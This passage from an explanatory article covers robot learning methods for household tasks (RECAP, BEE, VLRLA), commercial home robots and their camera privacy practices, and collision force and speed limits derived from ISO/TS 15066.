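This helps the method identify which action caused a failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that picks up the portafilter at a bad angle may not get stuck until it tries to lock it into the machine. A value function that has learned from such attempts should assign a lower value as soon as the robot makes the bad grasp.

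However, V also learns from attempts that an operator rescued, so it may rate the position just before a rescue too highly. The action that led there could then score too high.

### Training on good and bad actions together

An action gets a positive mark if its advantage is above a threshold, which differs between tasks. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts was above it. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they set it so that only about 10% was. An action with the example's advantage of 0.15 might therefore get a positive mark in one task and a negative one in another.

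The model receives the mark as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before it produces a movement. During training, it learns what both kinds of action look like. In use, it always receives the positive version. This technique, called advantage conditioning, can use all the training data, because even a failed attempt shows the model what a bad action is.

Suppose that in practice the robot grasped shirts by the hem 80% of the time and by the shoulders 20%, and that a quarter of the hem grasps and three quarters of the shoulder grasps earned a positive mark. Out of 100 grasps, 20 by the hem and 15 by the shoulders would be marked positive. A model prompted for a positive action will then choose the shoulders 15 times out of 35, or 43% of the time, instead of 20%. Another round of practice can raise this share further.

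The researchers can also exaggerate the shift after training. For each action *a*, they combine the model's choices with and without the mark:

new probability ∝ π(a) · [π(a | positive) / π(a)]^β

The robot chooses the shoulders 43% of the time with β = 1, as before, and 69% of the time with β = 2. To make it possible to adjust β, the researchers leave the mark out of 30% of the training examples, so the model also learns how the robot behaves without it. Amin and colleagues warn that high values of β can produce overly aggressive motions, so they rely mainly on the threshold and use β values of 1.5 to 2.5 where these help. Limiting β in this way is sensible on a workbench and would matter more with someone standing beside the robot.

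### Corrections always count as good

The program marks all of an operator's corrections as positive instead of calculating a mark for each one. The 2025 paper calls this reasonable on the assumption that "human experts always provide good corrective actions". Amin, Aniceto and colleagues presented a revised paper at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026. The revision concedes that operators cannot guarantee the best behaviour and that taking over mid-movement can be disruptive.

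The results of Teegavarapu and colleagues cast doubt on the assumption, because their practised operators often set the robot back. If an operator fumbles with a shirt for 50 steps of the 200-step task and makes no progress, the normal calculation would give an advantage of −0.25, one of the worst scores in the data. RECAP marks the fumbling as positive anyway, so the robot learns to fumble when asked for a good action.

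The damage is limited because the operators were experts and because the robot's own attempts supply many other positive examples. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone, and they leave finer points such as speed to practice. They used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts, because the robot had become nearly as fast as the expert and was hard to correct. Neither safeguard would help much in a household where a beginner did most of the correcting.

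### Results on laundry, coffee and boxes

The robot in these tests had three cameras and two arms on a fixed base, each arm with a simple gripper. The table compares the final model with a version that had learned only from demonstrations of the task. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Throughput | Final success |
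|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up 50% | Over 90% |
| Fold varied laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 | More than doubled | Below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | More than doubled | Over 90% |
| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Doubled in the second round | About 90% |

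The varied laundry included 11 types of clothing and linen, but its figures come from button-up shirts, one of the hardest types. Box assembly got slower after the first round of practice and improved only in the second, so one round does not always help.

The two main claims are that throughput more than doubled on the hardest tasks and that failures fell by about half. Throughput depends on both speed and reliability, and the gain probably came mostly from speed. For example, if a robot's failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, its success rate rises from 80% to 90%, which increases throughput by only 12.5%. To double throughput, it would also have to finish each attempt in about 44% less time.

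Many failures remain even after the rate is halved. The final robot still failed more than one time in ten with button-up shirts, and if that is half the earlier rate, it had failed more than one time in five before. At 90% success, a person would have to refold three items from a basket of 30. HIL-SERL was more reliable in its developers' tests, but its tasks were shorter and less varied.

The espresso results are unclear. Physical Intelligence reports that the success rate more than doubled, to above 90%. The robot must then have started below 50%, and its failure rate would have fallen by at least four-fifths, much more than half. The two claims may use different starting points. Both versions of the paper give the exact rates only in charts.

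Failures also vary in severity, which a single success rate doesn't show. Most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time, which is inconvenient but harmless. In the espresso task, failures include dropping the portafilter and spilling the coffee, which can burn someone if it's hot.

Physical Intelligence ran all these tests itself. Human raters judged each attempt against a list of criteria, such as the quality of the fold. According to Amin and colleagues, the robot was tested in the same setting where it had practised, so the success rates apply to familiar places and equipment. As with HIL-SERL, the results do not include collisions or contact forces, and the reward favours speed.

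### Which parts of the method made the difference

To test advantage conditioning, the researchers trained the model on the same laundry data with two older methods. One, advantage-weighted regression, copies all the recorded actions but gives bad ones much less weight. The resulting robot folded fairly reliably but slowly. The other, PPO, adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward. It stayed stable only when the researchers allowed very small changes to the policy, and it hardly improved on the robot that had learned from demonstrations. The comparison slightly favoured the older methods, because they used data that RECAP's improving robots had collected.

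Amin and colleagues also removed the robot's unaided practice attempts from the training data. Performance on T-shirts and shorts fell, which they take as evidence that practice adds something to demonstrations and corrections. But they collected no corrections during practice on this task, so the drop may show only that practice adds something to demonstrations. They found that the relative value of corrections and practice depended on the task, and that using both usually worked best.

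In another test, the researchers tried to stop the robot from making one specific mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position that often led to this mistake, and counted only folds with the collar centred and facing up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

This shows that RECAP can remove a particular bad habit, but it is unclear how much people helped. The main text of the 2025 paper credits the result to reinforcement learning without human corrections, but its appendix lists about 1,000 unaided attempts and 658 with corrections for the same test. If the appendix is right, the test does not show that the robot can unlearn a bad habit without human corrections.

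### Two hours of laundry and a day of coffee

The claim about real homes rests on a run in which the robot folded 50 items of laundry it had never handled, in a home that was new to it. It worked for over two hours without interruption, taking about two and a half minutes per item. In a factory, it assembled and labelled 59 boxes for packaging chocolates.

In the longest run, the robot made espresso drinks. The 2025 paper reports 13 hours straight, while Physical Intelligence describes a run from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours. The difference might come from breaks, or the two sources might describe separate runs.

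Earlier robots often got stuck quickly, and runs like these show that this one does not. They are weaker evidence that it folds well, because a robot can continue "without interruption" after folding a shirt badly. The company gives no success rate for the laundry run in the new home. A run in one home is also little evidence of how the robot would do in another, where the table may be lower or a cat may be lying on the laundry.

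### Who taught the robot, and when

Expert operators, rather than anyone in the home, taught this robot, using remote control to correct it. People also labelled the outcomes and reset the task between attempts. The robot collected a batch of attempts with one version of the model, and the researchers then trained the next version on their computers, so the robot did not learn while it worked.

Each round of training took an average of about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre processor, and the longest took 520. With eight H100s, an average round would take about a day. The researchers started each round from the original pre-trained model and used all the data collected so far, because this stopped the model from drifting over several rounds.

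A robot retrained in rounds adapts more slowly than one that learns during use. A household that dislikes how it folds towels has to wait for the next version, but the company can test that version before releasing it.

By early 2026, some paying customers already had robots that ran a related model and also learned in rounds. In Physical Intelligence (2026), the company Weave describes laundry-folding robots in businesses around San Francisco. They ran π0.6, the model from which the RECAP version was developed, with ordinary training on demonstrations. Remote specialists stepped in when a fold went wrong. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the model's pre-training, interventions per load fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. Weave supplied these figures itself, and they do not measure what RECAP would add.

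### Learning during practice: BEE

A robot can also update its policy between movements while an operator corrects it. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, did this with an AgiBot robot. They took an earlier Physical Intelligence model, trained it on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task, and froze it. A small second network learned to adjust the frozen model's movements, much as in *Res-HIL*.

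BEE differs from RECAP in how far it trusts a correction. A separate network, the correction model, learns from pairs of actions, each consisting of what the frozen model proposed and what the operator did instead. For every joint, it predicts the operator's movement, â, and how much such movements usually vary, σ. Training then discourages the robot from departing from the operator where the operator is consistent. It measures the departure as

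ρ = average over all joints of (a − â)² / σ²

Suppose σ is 0.2 for the shoulder and 0.6 for the wrist. If the robot's movement differs from the prediction by 0.2 at the shoulder, the shoulder contributes 1 to the average. The same difference at the wrist contributes 0.11. The method is designed to keep ρ below 0.3, so the robot has to follow the operator closely with its shoulder but can search for better movements with its wrist. On the phone-charging task, the operator's corrections did vary about three times as much at one joint as at another.

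Each method in the comparison had 90 episodes of robot time per real task. BEE used about 20 of these for recorded corrections and 70 for practice. Each success rate below comes from 60 trials.

| Task | Success before practice | Success after BEE | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 100% | 12.2% |
| Hang a snack packet on a rack | 0% | 85% | 17.0% |
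| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 90% | 65.3% |
| Place a bowl (simulated, 45 episodes) | 28.3% | 90% | 27.4% |

The rates for the charger and the cloth cover only the final, precise part of each task, so they don't include failures to pick up the cable or the cloth. The average rose from 38.8% to 91.2%.

When Zhao and colleagues trained the robot to copy the operator's corrections on the charger task, its success rate fell from 90% to 63.3%. Other methods that assume corrections are always right could have the same problem. The result may not apply to RECAP, which also learns from marked attempts by the robot.

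BEE has a weakness too, since consistent corrections can still be bad ones. If an operator always approaches the socket from an awkward angle, the correction model predicts a small σ, and the robot has to stay close to that angle. The predictions are also less reliable where there are few corrections, and Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators to future work. In a family, people's corrections might vary because they disagree, and the method would then give the robot more freedom to deviate from them.

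The limit on ρ works as a penalty in training, and the robot kept exceeding it in some situations throughout, so it is not a safety limit either. BEE learns only during practice. Before the robot goes to work, Zhao and colleagues switch off the corrections and the random exploration, and the robot then runs the finished policy.

### Adapting in use with fixed parameters: VLRLA

A robot can adapt in someone's home without retraining if it has a memory of earlier attempts. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a memory to existing vision-language-action models. The memory stores what the robot saw, what it did and the reward that followed, across several attempts at a task. An added network reads the memory and adjusts the signals that the model uses to choose its next movement, without changing any parameters.

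The network has to learn beforehand how to use its memory. For a task with real fruit, the researchers first recorded the robot working alone. They then had an operator control the first third of each attempt, later the first two thirds, and finally all of it. By training on these recordings in order, the network learns how attempts improve and can continue the pattern from its own early attempts.

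In simulation, the average success rate over 12 tasks was 63.4%, against 50.9% for the original model. On the six tasks not used to train the added network, the gain was smaller, from 53.3% to 60.6%. In the test with real fruit, the robot put an apple, a starfruit or a grape into a bowl or onto a plate, with four attempts in a row and 15 runs per fruit.

| Fruit | Original model | First attempt | Second | Third | Fourth |
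|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 46.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Starfruit | 40.0% | 26.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Grape | 53.3% | 60.0% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| All | 46.7% | 42.2% | 48.9% | 60.0% | 62.2% |

By the fourth attempt, the robot succeeded in 28 of 45 runs, compared with 21 for the original model. A difference of seven could be due to chance, though the steady rise for apples and starfruit suggests that the memory helped. The robot still failed more than a third of the time, and it started out slightly worse than the model without a memory.

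Another test is closer to what a household might want. The researchers put a green plate and a yellow plate on a table and told the robot to put a power adapter "into the plate", without saying which one. It received a reward of 1 only if it chose the plate they had in mind. Its success rate rose after the first attempt, once it had a reward to guide its choice. Similarly, if a person told a robot once that it had put the mugs on the wrong shelf, it might choose the other shelf next time. A robot trained with RECAP would need another round of data collection and retraining to learn this.

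Memories can also be transferred between robots. In simulation, Shi and colleagues loaded the history of one run into another with a different starting position, and initial success on one task rose from about 55% to 70%. A replacement robot could therefore start with what the old one had learned about a home. Any wrong reward would presumably be copied with the rest of the history, much as a trainer's mistake can be repeated when advice is stored and reused.

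Robots using VLRLA could behave differently in every home, even if the company tested the model before sale and never changed a parameter, because each robot has a different memory. Tests with an empty memory would cover only a robot's first attempt.

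## Robots now working in homes: remote operators and fixed models

The robots that companies and researchers brought into homes in 2026 did little or no learning there. People steered some remotely, and others ran models that engineers had already finished training. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sends out remotely controlled humanoid cleaners. The robotics company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home robot that its staff can also steer remotely. Figure, another maker of humanoids, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes without retraining it there. Researchers at Stanford and Caltech built HomeBody, in which a general AI model directs a humanoid's existing skills.

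| System | What people contribute | What the robot learns in the home | Who controls updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau's cleaning service | Operators steer the robot and direct its work | Nothing reported, but the recordings train later models | Tau |
| 1X NEO | Owners give instructions and can book a remote operator | Booked sessions help teach it new chores | 1X |
| Figure Helix 2.5 | People supply recordings of human behaviour made elsewhere | Nothing | Figure |
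| HomeBody | Engineers supply the skills, and the user gives an instruction | A map and stored images, with no change to its skills | The researchers and whoever supplies the AI model |

### A cleaner with a person at the controls

In late July 2026, Tau began offering hour-long cleanings for $30 to invited customers in San Francisco. It had eight robots at the time and reserved most of them for development, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Staff bring a robot to the home, and a trained operator at Tau's facility steers it while software helps with balance and motor control.

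It is hard to tell how much the robot does by itself. In August, Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that people mostly decided where it should vacuum. By November, his co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl claimed that it could vacuum and mop without human help, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), a summary of a reporter's test of the service. The robot still needed an operator to help it make beds and fold laundry. The operator performs the motions, and sensors transmit them to the robot to copy.

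During the reporter's first cleaning, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A remotely operated robot can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to its own abilities. The second visit went more smoothly, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Another customer thought it sprayed and wiped a surface fairly well but did less well on the bathtub, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, which draws on a Reuters report.

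Each visit also produces training data, because the computer records the operator's commands alongside the camera images. Koch says Tau will first train its robots to imitate people and then to outperform them. *Tau Robotics*, a page by the investor Pebblebed, lists reinforcement learning among the company's research methods. Tau could treat an operator's takeovers as corrections, much as in HIL-SERL, but it would have to deal with the operators' mistakes, because a model that simply copied the recordings might learn to leave taps dripping.

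By November, Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings and raised its prices to $60 for a weekly visit with two robots or $100 for a single visit. Koch plans to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each takes an hour and every robot has its own operator, that would require 1,000 hours of steering a week, or 25 people each steering for a full 40 hours. Sending two robots to every home would double this. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau has no stated plan to phase out remote operation, but Koch told CBS News that he expects to phase it out around 2028 or 2029.

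### Orders for NEO, but no public count of deliveries

1X put NEO on sale in October 2025, for $20,000 or $499 a month. In April, 1X (2026) announced that it had sold its entire first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. Buyers can reserve one with a refundable $200 deposit, so some of those sales may never lead to deliveries. 1X was sending the first robots from its factory to its own laboratory and to internal home testing.

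In late September 2026, 1X was still taking pre-orders and promising to start US deliveries that year, according to Market Business News. There appeared to be no public count of delivered robots and no body of owners' reports. The best independent evidence was almost a year old. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day testing NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, and that the robot completed no tasks on its own. An employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said NEO would do most tasks by itself in 2026, but conceded that the quality would not be great at first.

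1X says NEO will initially be able to open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. According to The Robot Report, the owner can book a remote operator for a chore that NEO doesn't know, and the operator does the job and helps the robot learn it. 1X also promises new abilities with each software update. This arrangement resembles learning across a fleet, but it is unclear whether a remote session can also change one household's robot directly.

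In another announcement, 1X claims that NEO is "starting to learn on its own" and can generate actions in countless situations. A fixed model can also generate actions in that many situations if its training was varied enough. To show that NEO learns in the home, 1X would need evidence that the same robot gets better at a task there because of its own earlier attempts.

### Figure's fixed model in 30 unfamiliar homes

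Figure's test tells us more about what a robot can do without an operator. Its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and put them away, and made beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of the training data came from those homes. Gulf News reports that Figure used a fixed version of the system for each task and did not adapt it from house to house.

The robots completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour, which it collects through a phone app (*Introducing Index*). Figure otherwise trained both models the same way, including on the three tasks, so the difference is good evidence that the human data helped.

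A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, so small improvements at each stage compound. Suppose that making a bed has ten stages. If the robot succeeds at each stage 79% of the time, it will finish about 9% of beds. Raising that rate to 94.4% brings the finished beds to about 56%. The actual stages are unlikely to be equally hard or independent, but the example shows how a robot can handle most of a chore and still fail to finish it nearly half the time.

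The result is also unlikely to be far off by chance. If Figure tested each chore once in every home, for 90 trials in total, the margin of error around 56% would be about 10 percentage points. A larger source of uncertainty is that Figure ran the test itself and nobody has peer-reviewed it. The company also cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. The three chores are a small part of housework, and the success rate does not distinguish between a failure that leaves a towel badly folded and one that leaves a lamp on the floor.

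Developers still rarely show robots succeeding in unfamiliar homes. Epoch AI, a research institute, warns in a review that most demonstrations use robots trained for specific tasks in specific settings, and that readers should not assume the skills transfer unless the developers show that they do.

### A general model choosing among ready-made skills

The Unitree G1 humanoid in *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does not need its movements retrained for each home. It has a small library of skills, including walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, selects which skill to use and where. The model is OpenAI's GPT Astra, and unlike a vision-language-action model, it does not produce the movements itself.

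The robot first explores the room, with Astra choosing where it should go. The robot records camera images and laser scans, which Astra uses to build a simulated copy of the room. When a person gives an instruction, Astra uses this copy and the stored images to plan. After the robot performs each skill, Astra receives the result and can choose again if something went wrong.

In one demonstration, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to get it. The medicine was out of sight in a drawer, which the robot found using its stored images. It opened the drawer, handed over the medicine and then threw away a spoiled carton. In the other demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags on a kitchen island and threw out cartons of spoiled milk and juice. These demonstrations in one kitchen show that the approach can work, but not how often it succeeds.

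The robot stores an image of the room without changing its parameters. It can therefore adapt to a new layout immediately, but the image becomes wrong if someone moves the medicine. Testing only the robot's skills would also miss errors in the vision-language model's choice of object, because the robot can grasp and hand over the wrong bottle perfectly. Replacing the model could change these choices even if the skills stay the same, so engineers would have to test the combination again.

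### What a success rate means over a week

A household will probably ask for far more than one chore a day. At 20 tasks a day, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails on average once every five days (20 × 0.01 = 0.2 failures a day). Its chance of completing every task is 82% over a day (0.99²⁰) and 24% over a week (0.99¹⁴⁰).

The table extends this to other success rates. Its last column gives the number of tests a robot must pass in a row before its makers can claim at least that success rate with 95% confidence.

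| Success rate | Failures at 20 tasks a day | Tests passed in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | About 9 a day | 6 |
| 90% | 2 a day | 29 |
| 99% | 1 every 5 days | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 every 50 days | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 every 500 days | About 30,000 |

A failure every five days might be acceptable if it leaves a towel on the floor, which takes a few seconds to pick up, but a tap left running could cost more than the robot saves. The injury rate is a separate figure, and it matters even when it is tiny. If ten thousand robots each completed 99% of their tasks and failed once every five days, there would be 2,000 failures a day. If one in a thousand of those failures hurt somebody, there would be two injuries a day.

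An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across homes. Suppose robots in 100 homes each attempt 20 tasks a day and succeed 99% of the time, which leaves 20 failures a day. The failures might be spread evenly, with one in each home every five days. Or 20 homes might each have one chore that fails every day, perhaps because of a stiff drawer or a mug with an odd handle, while the other 80 have no failures.

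### Whether a home robot should learn from use

Those 20 homes are the best argument for learning from use. A fixed model without a memory will probably keep failing at the stiff drawer until its maker sends a new version, and the maker may never hear about the drawer. A robot that learned from its attempts, or from one correction by the owner, could fix the problem that week. Learning would help much less with failures that are spread evenly and have no common cause.

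Homes differ enough to affect how well a robot works. In Physical Intelligence's tests of an earlier model, π0.5, the robot followed instructions involving unfamiliar objects 94% of the time, compared with 33% for a version trained without data from robots placed in many other homes. This supports gathering data from many homes before release, which can also help a fixed model, but it does not show that a robot has to learn in each customer's home. Figure's 9% and 56% do not show this either, because both models were fixed during the test.

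Engineers can test a fixed model before they release it. At 20 tasks a day, one robot would take 15 days to reach the 299 successes needed to support a claim of 99% success. A company can run this test once, with several robots, for a version that thousands of homes will use. If each robot changed its own policy every night, each home would need its own 15-day test, and the policy would change again after the first day of testing.

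A robot's behaviour can vary even when its model is fixed. HomeBody's behaviour also depends on its memory, as VLRLA's does, and a NEO under remote control is only as careful as its operator, so a test of the model alone would miss both. A company could still get some of the benefit of both approaches by letting a robot remember where things go while keeping its movements fixed between tested updates. Retraining in rounds, as with RECAP, can then improve the skills themselves. The household with the stiff drawer would have to wait for the next round, but that is easier to accept than waiting for a fix to a robot that keeps bumping into someone.

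Even this compromise requires the company to learn about failures, and the usual way to do that is to record them.

### What the cameras record and who sees it

Tau's robots have cameras on the head and both wrists, and customers cannot turn off the recording. The company stores the video along with depth measurements, the robot's movements and the operator's commands. It has disabled the microphones, so the operator can talk to people in the home through a speaker but cannot hear them.

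The operator sees the live video. Supervisors and support staff can see it if there is a complaint or a safety problem, and Tau's engineers and some outside contractors have access to the data. The live feed goes only to Tau's own facility, but The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) points out that staff can view stored video from elsewhere. Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks Tau to delete it, and its licence to use the footage continues after the customer closes their account.

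Tau does not blur faces in the footage it trains on, but it promises not to use facial recognition or sell the data. It keeps its robots out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in. Customers can also put other rooms or objects off limits, but this depends on the operator following instructions received before the visit.

Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the cameras could also capture receipts and bills. A wrist camera could get a particularly good view of them when the robot clears a desk. Keeping the robot out of the bedroom would not stop its cameras from capturing bank statements left in the kitchen.

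1X promises no-go areas for NEO and the option to blur people's faces. Owners schedule the remote sessions, so they can put papers away first. NEO also has four microphones so that people can talk to it. Its onboard processor can handle perception and decisions without relying heavily on remote computers, which could keep more ordinary camera data in the home. But a remote operator has to receive the images, and blurring faces does not hide a prescription or a child's school timetable.

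HomeBody's vision-language model also raises a privacy question, because if it runs on its supplier's computers, the robot has to send images of the kitchen there before it can decide what to do. Figure's fixed model did not need training data from the test homes, but other people had to record their own activities to provide that data. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes another source of such data, a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes.

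### Consent from people who did not book the robot

The person who books a cleaning agrees to Tau's terms, but the robot also records their partner, guests and children. Tau requires an adult to be at home throughout and lets anyone present stop the visit. If someone does, the customer loses the fee unless Tau decides to refund it. The right to stop the visit doesn't help a guest who is embarrassed to ask or doesn't know that the robot is recording. A young child can't judge what it means for a company to keep a video of them indefinitely, so the adult decides for them.

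Stopping the visit does not delete what the robot has already recorded. The customer can ask Tau to delete the footage, but Tau says it cannot "un-train" a model that has already learned from it, so a guest who objects a month later may be too late. The promise not to use facial recognition protects guests from being tracked across visits, but it also prevents Tau from searching its archive for one guest's face. Tau would have to find the footage by address and date, with the customer's help.

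*Privacy in the age of robotics*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), recommends clear notices at the entrances to areas where robots operate. In a home, it would be more useful to tell guests before they arrive, so they can choose another day. A company could also blur everyone except the customer by default. This would probably remove little of what a cleaning robot needs to learn, although the robot also has to recognise people to avoid them.

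In December 2022 and January 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, had sent video from product testers' homes to contractors abroad. The contractors labelled it for AI training, and some of the images leaked. iRobot said its agreement with the testers covered this use of their data, but some testers felt they had not agreed to it, according to Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me?*.

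Tau lets its labelling contractor view footage but not download it. This makes the archive harder to copy, but a worker can still photograph a screen. Removing faces and documents before labelling would offer better protection, but Tau has chosen not to blur faces. Tau's customers can't have their homes cleaned without contributing to the training data, and Tau says its price reflects this. Asking them separately about training would give them a choice. Ecovacs, another maker of robot vacuums, said it trained its AI on data from users who had joined its product improvement programme, according to Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*.

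## Preventing injury while a robot learns near people

A robot that learns by trial and error will sometimes make untested movements, and in a home there may be someone within reach. Engineers can limit how hard the robot hits, train it to avoid hazards, or have a person ready to take over. Limits on how hard it hits have the firmest basis in physics and can apply from the robot's first random movement.

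### How hard an arm pushes

Many robot arms use impedance control, in which the motors imitate a spring and a damper. The policy chooses a target position, and the controller pulls the gripper towards it with a force of

F = K·(x_target − x) − D·v

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, D is the damping and v is the gripper's speed. If a hand blocks the gripper 5 centimetres short of its target, the arm pushes with 25 newtons at a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, about the weight of a 2.5-kilogram bag, and with 250 newtons at a stiffness of 5,000.

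The usual limits for the back of an adult's hand are 280 newtons in the first half second and 140 after that, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). The stiffer arm would therefore exceed the limit if it kept pushing. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the target no more than a few centimetres ahead of the gripper, which works even if the policy's choices are random.

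A soft spring does little to reduce the force of the first impact, which depends mainly on the arm's speed and mass. It also stores energy while something blocks the arm. For example, a spring with a stiffness of 500 N/m deflected by 5 cm stores ½ × 500 × 0.05² ≈ 0.6 joules. If a person's hand is blocking the arm and they pull it away, some of that energy turns into motion and the arm jumps forward. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe controllers that reduce the stiffness to keep the kinetic and stored energy within a limit.

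### From permitted force to permitted speed

The force limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people. It models a collision as a robot of mass m_R hitting a body part of mass m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the flesh. If the flesh can tolerate a force F_max, the most energy it can safely store is

U_max = F_max² / 2k

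During the collision, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. The flesh is then at its most compressed, and it holds the energy that the movement has lost:

U = ½ · v² · m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = F_max · √[(1/m_R + 1/m_H) / k]

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that ISO/TS 15066 assumes the robot and the person don't bounce apart after a collision. Zanella and colleagues show that the result holds without this assumption, because the force peaks before any bounce.

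For the forehead, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a force limit of 130 newtons, a stiffness of 150,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. At that force limit, the forehead can absorb 130² / (2 × 150,000) = 0.056 joules. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts, plus the full mass of anything it carries. Zanella and colleagues calculate 5.545 kilograms for an unloaded Franka Panda, a common research arm. With these values, the arm may move at up to 0.21 metres per second.

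If the person's head is against a wall, it can't recoil, so the term 1/m_H drops to zero and the speed limit falls to 0.14 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for leaving this change out of its model, because the model can then underestimate the danger to a trapped hand or head.

In this model, force rises in proportion to speed. At 3 metres per second, the speed at which the simulated robot crossed a room, the Panda would hit a forehead with a force of about 1,800 newtons, 14 times the limit.

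Zanella and colleagues also calculated limits for other parts of the body. For the first column of speeds below, they assumed that the person can recoil and averaged over many arm positions. For the second, they assumed that the person may be trapped and used the simpler estimate of the arm's mass.

| Body part | Speed limit if free to recoil | Speed limit if possibly trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
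| Lower legs | 0.83 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 m/s | 0.31 m/s |

A robot that can't tell what it might hit must assume it could trap someone's face. At 0.10 metres per second, it would take ten seconds to carry a mug one metre. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that avoid this delay by applying the force limits only when someone is close, and otherwise monitoring the person's distance. In a kitchen, this approach depends on detecting every person, including a toddler behind a cupboard door.

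Engineers can build an energy limit into the learning process. Zanella and colleagues describe an experiment in which a deep reinforcement learning program worked with an "energy tank", a limited amount of energy that its controller could use to move the robot. The limit can apply during training and afterwards. However, a large tank still allows a dangerous burst of power, while a very small one doesn't hold enough energy for ordinary chores. Lifting a 2-kilogram pan by 30 centimetres takes about 6 joules, roughly 100 times what the forehead can absorb, so a robot that lifts pans also needs a separate limit on speed.

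### Children, knives and hot drinks

The force limits draw on a study in which researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded how much force it took to cause pain. Pain usually starts before injury, so the limits leave some margin for adults, but the study doesn't establish how much force a child can tolerate.

The formula is hard to apply to children because the force a child's forehead can tolerate is not known. Reducing the head's mass from 4.4 to 3 kilograms raises the permitted speed from 0.21 to 0.24 metres per second, because a lighter head recoils more easily. But if a child's forehead could tolerate only half as much force as an adult's, the permitted speed would halve. Researchers have measured the energy that breaks infant skull specimens, but this doesn't show what would bruise a living child. Zanella and colleagues say that accurate data on mild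 injuries are largely unavailable for people in general.

Height also matters, because a small child's face may be level with an adult's waist. An arm designed around adults could be moving there at the speed allowed for the torso, which could be seven or eight times the limit for a face.

The limits also depend on what the robot is holding. The published forces assume a contact area of about one square centimetre, and the permitted speed shrinks in proportion to the area. If the tip of a knife has a hundredth of that area, the permitted speed falls from 0.21 metres per second to about 2 millimetres per second, so engineers would have to keep the knife away from people. Force limits also don't cover heat, so an arm could stay within them and still scald someone with coffee.

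The 2025 revision of the industrial standard ISO 10218-2 no longer uses "collaborative" to describe a robot itself, only a particular application of it. By the same reasoning, a household robot that is safe when wiping a table needs a new assessment before it starts chopping vegetables, even if its arm and motors are unchanged.

### The Figure lawsuit and the missing injury rates

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the F.02 humanoid produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull in internal impact tests, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). He also alleges that a malfunctioning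 robot left a gash in a steel refrigerator door. News reports differ on whether the gash was a quarter or three quarters of an inch deep.

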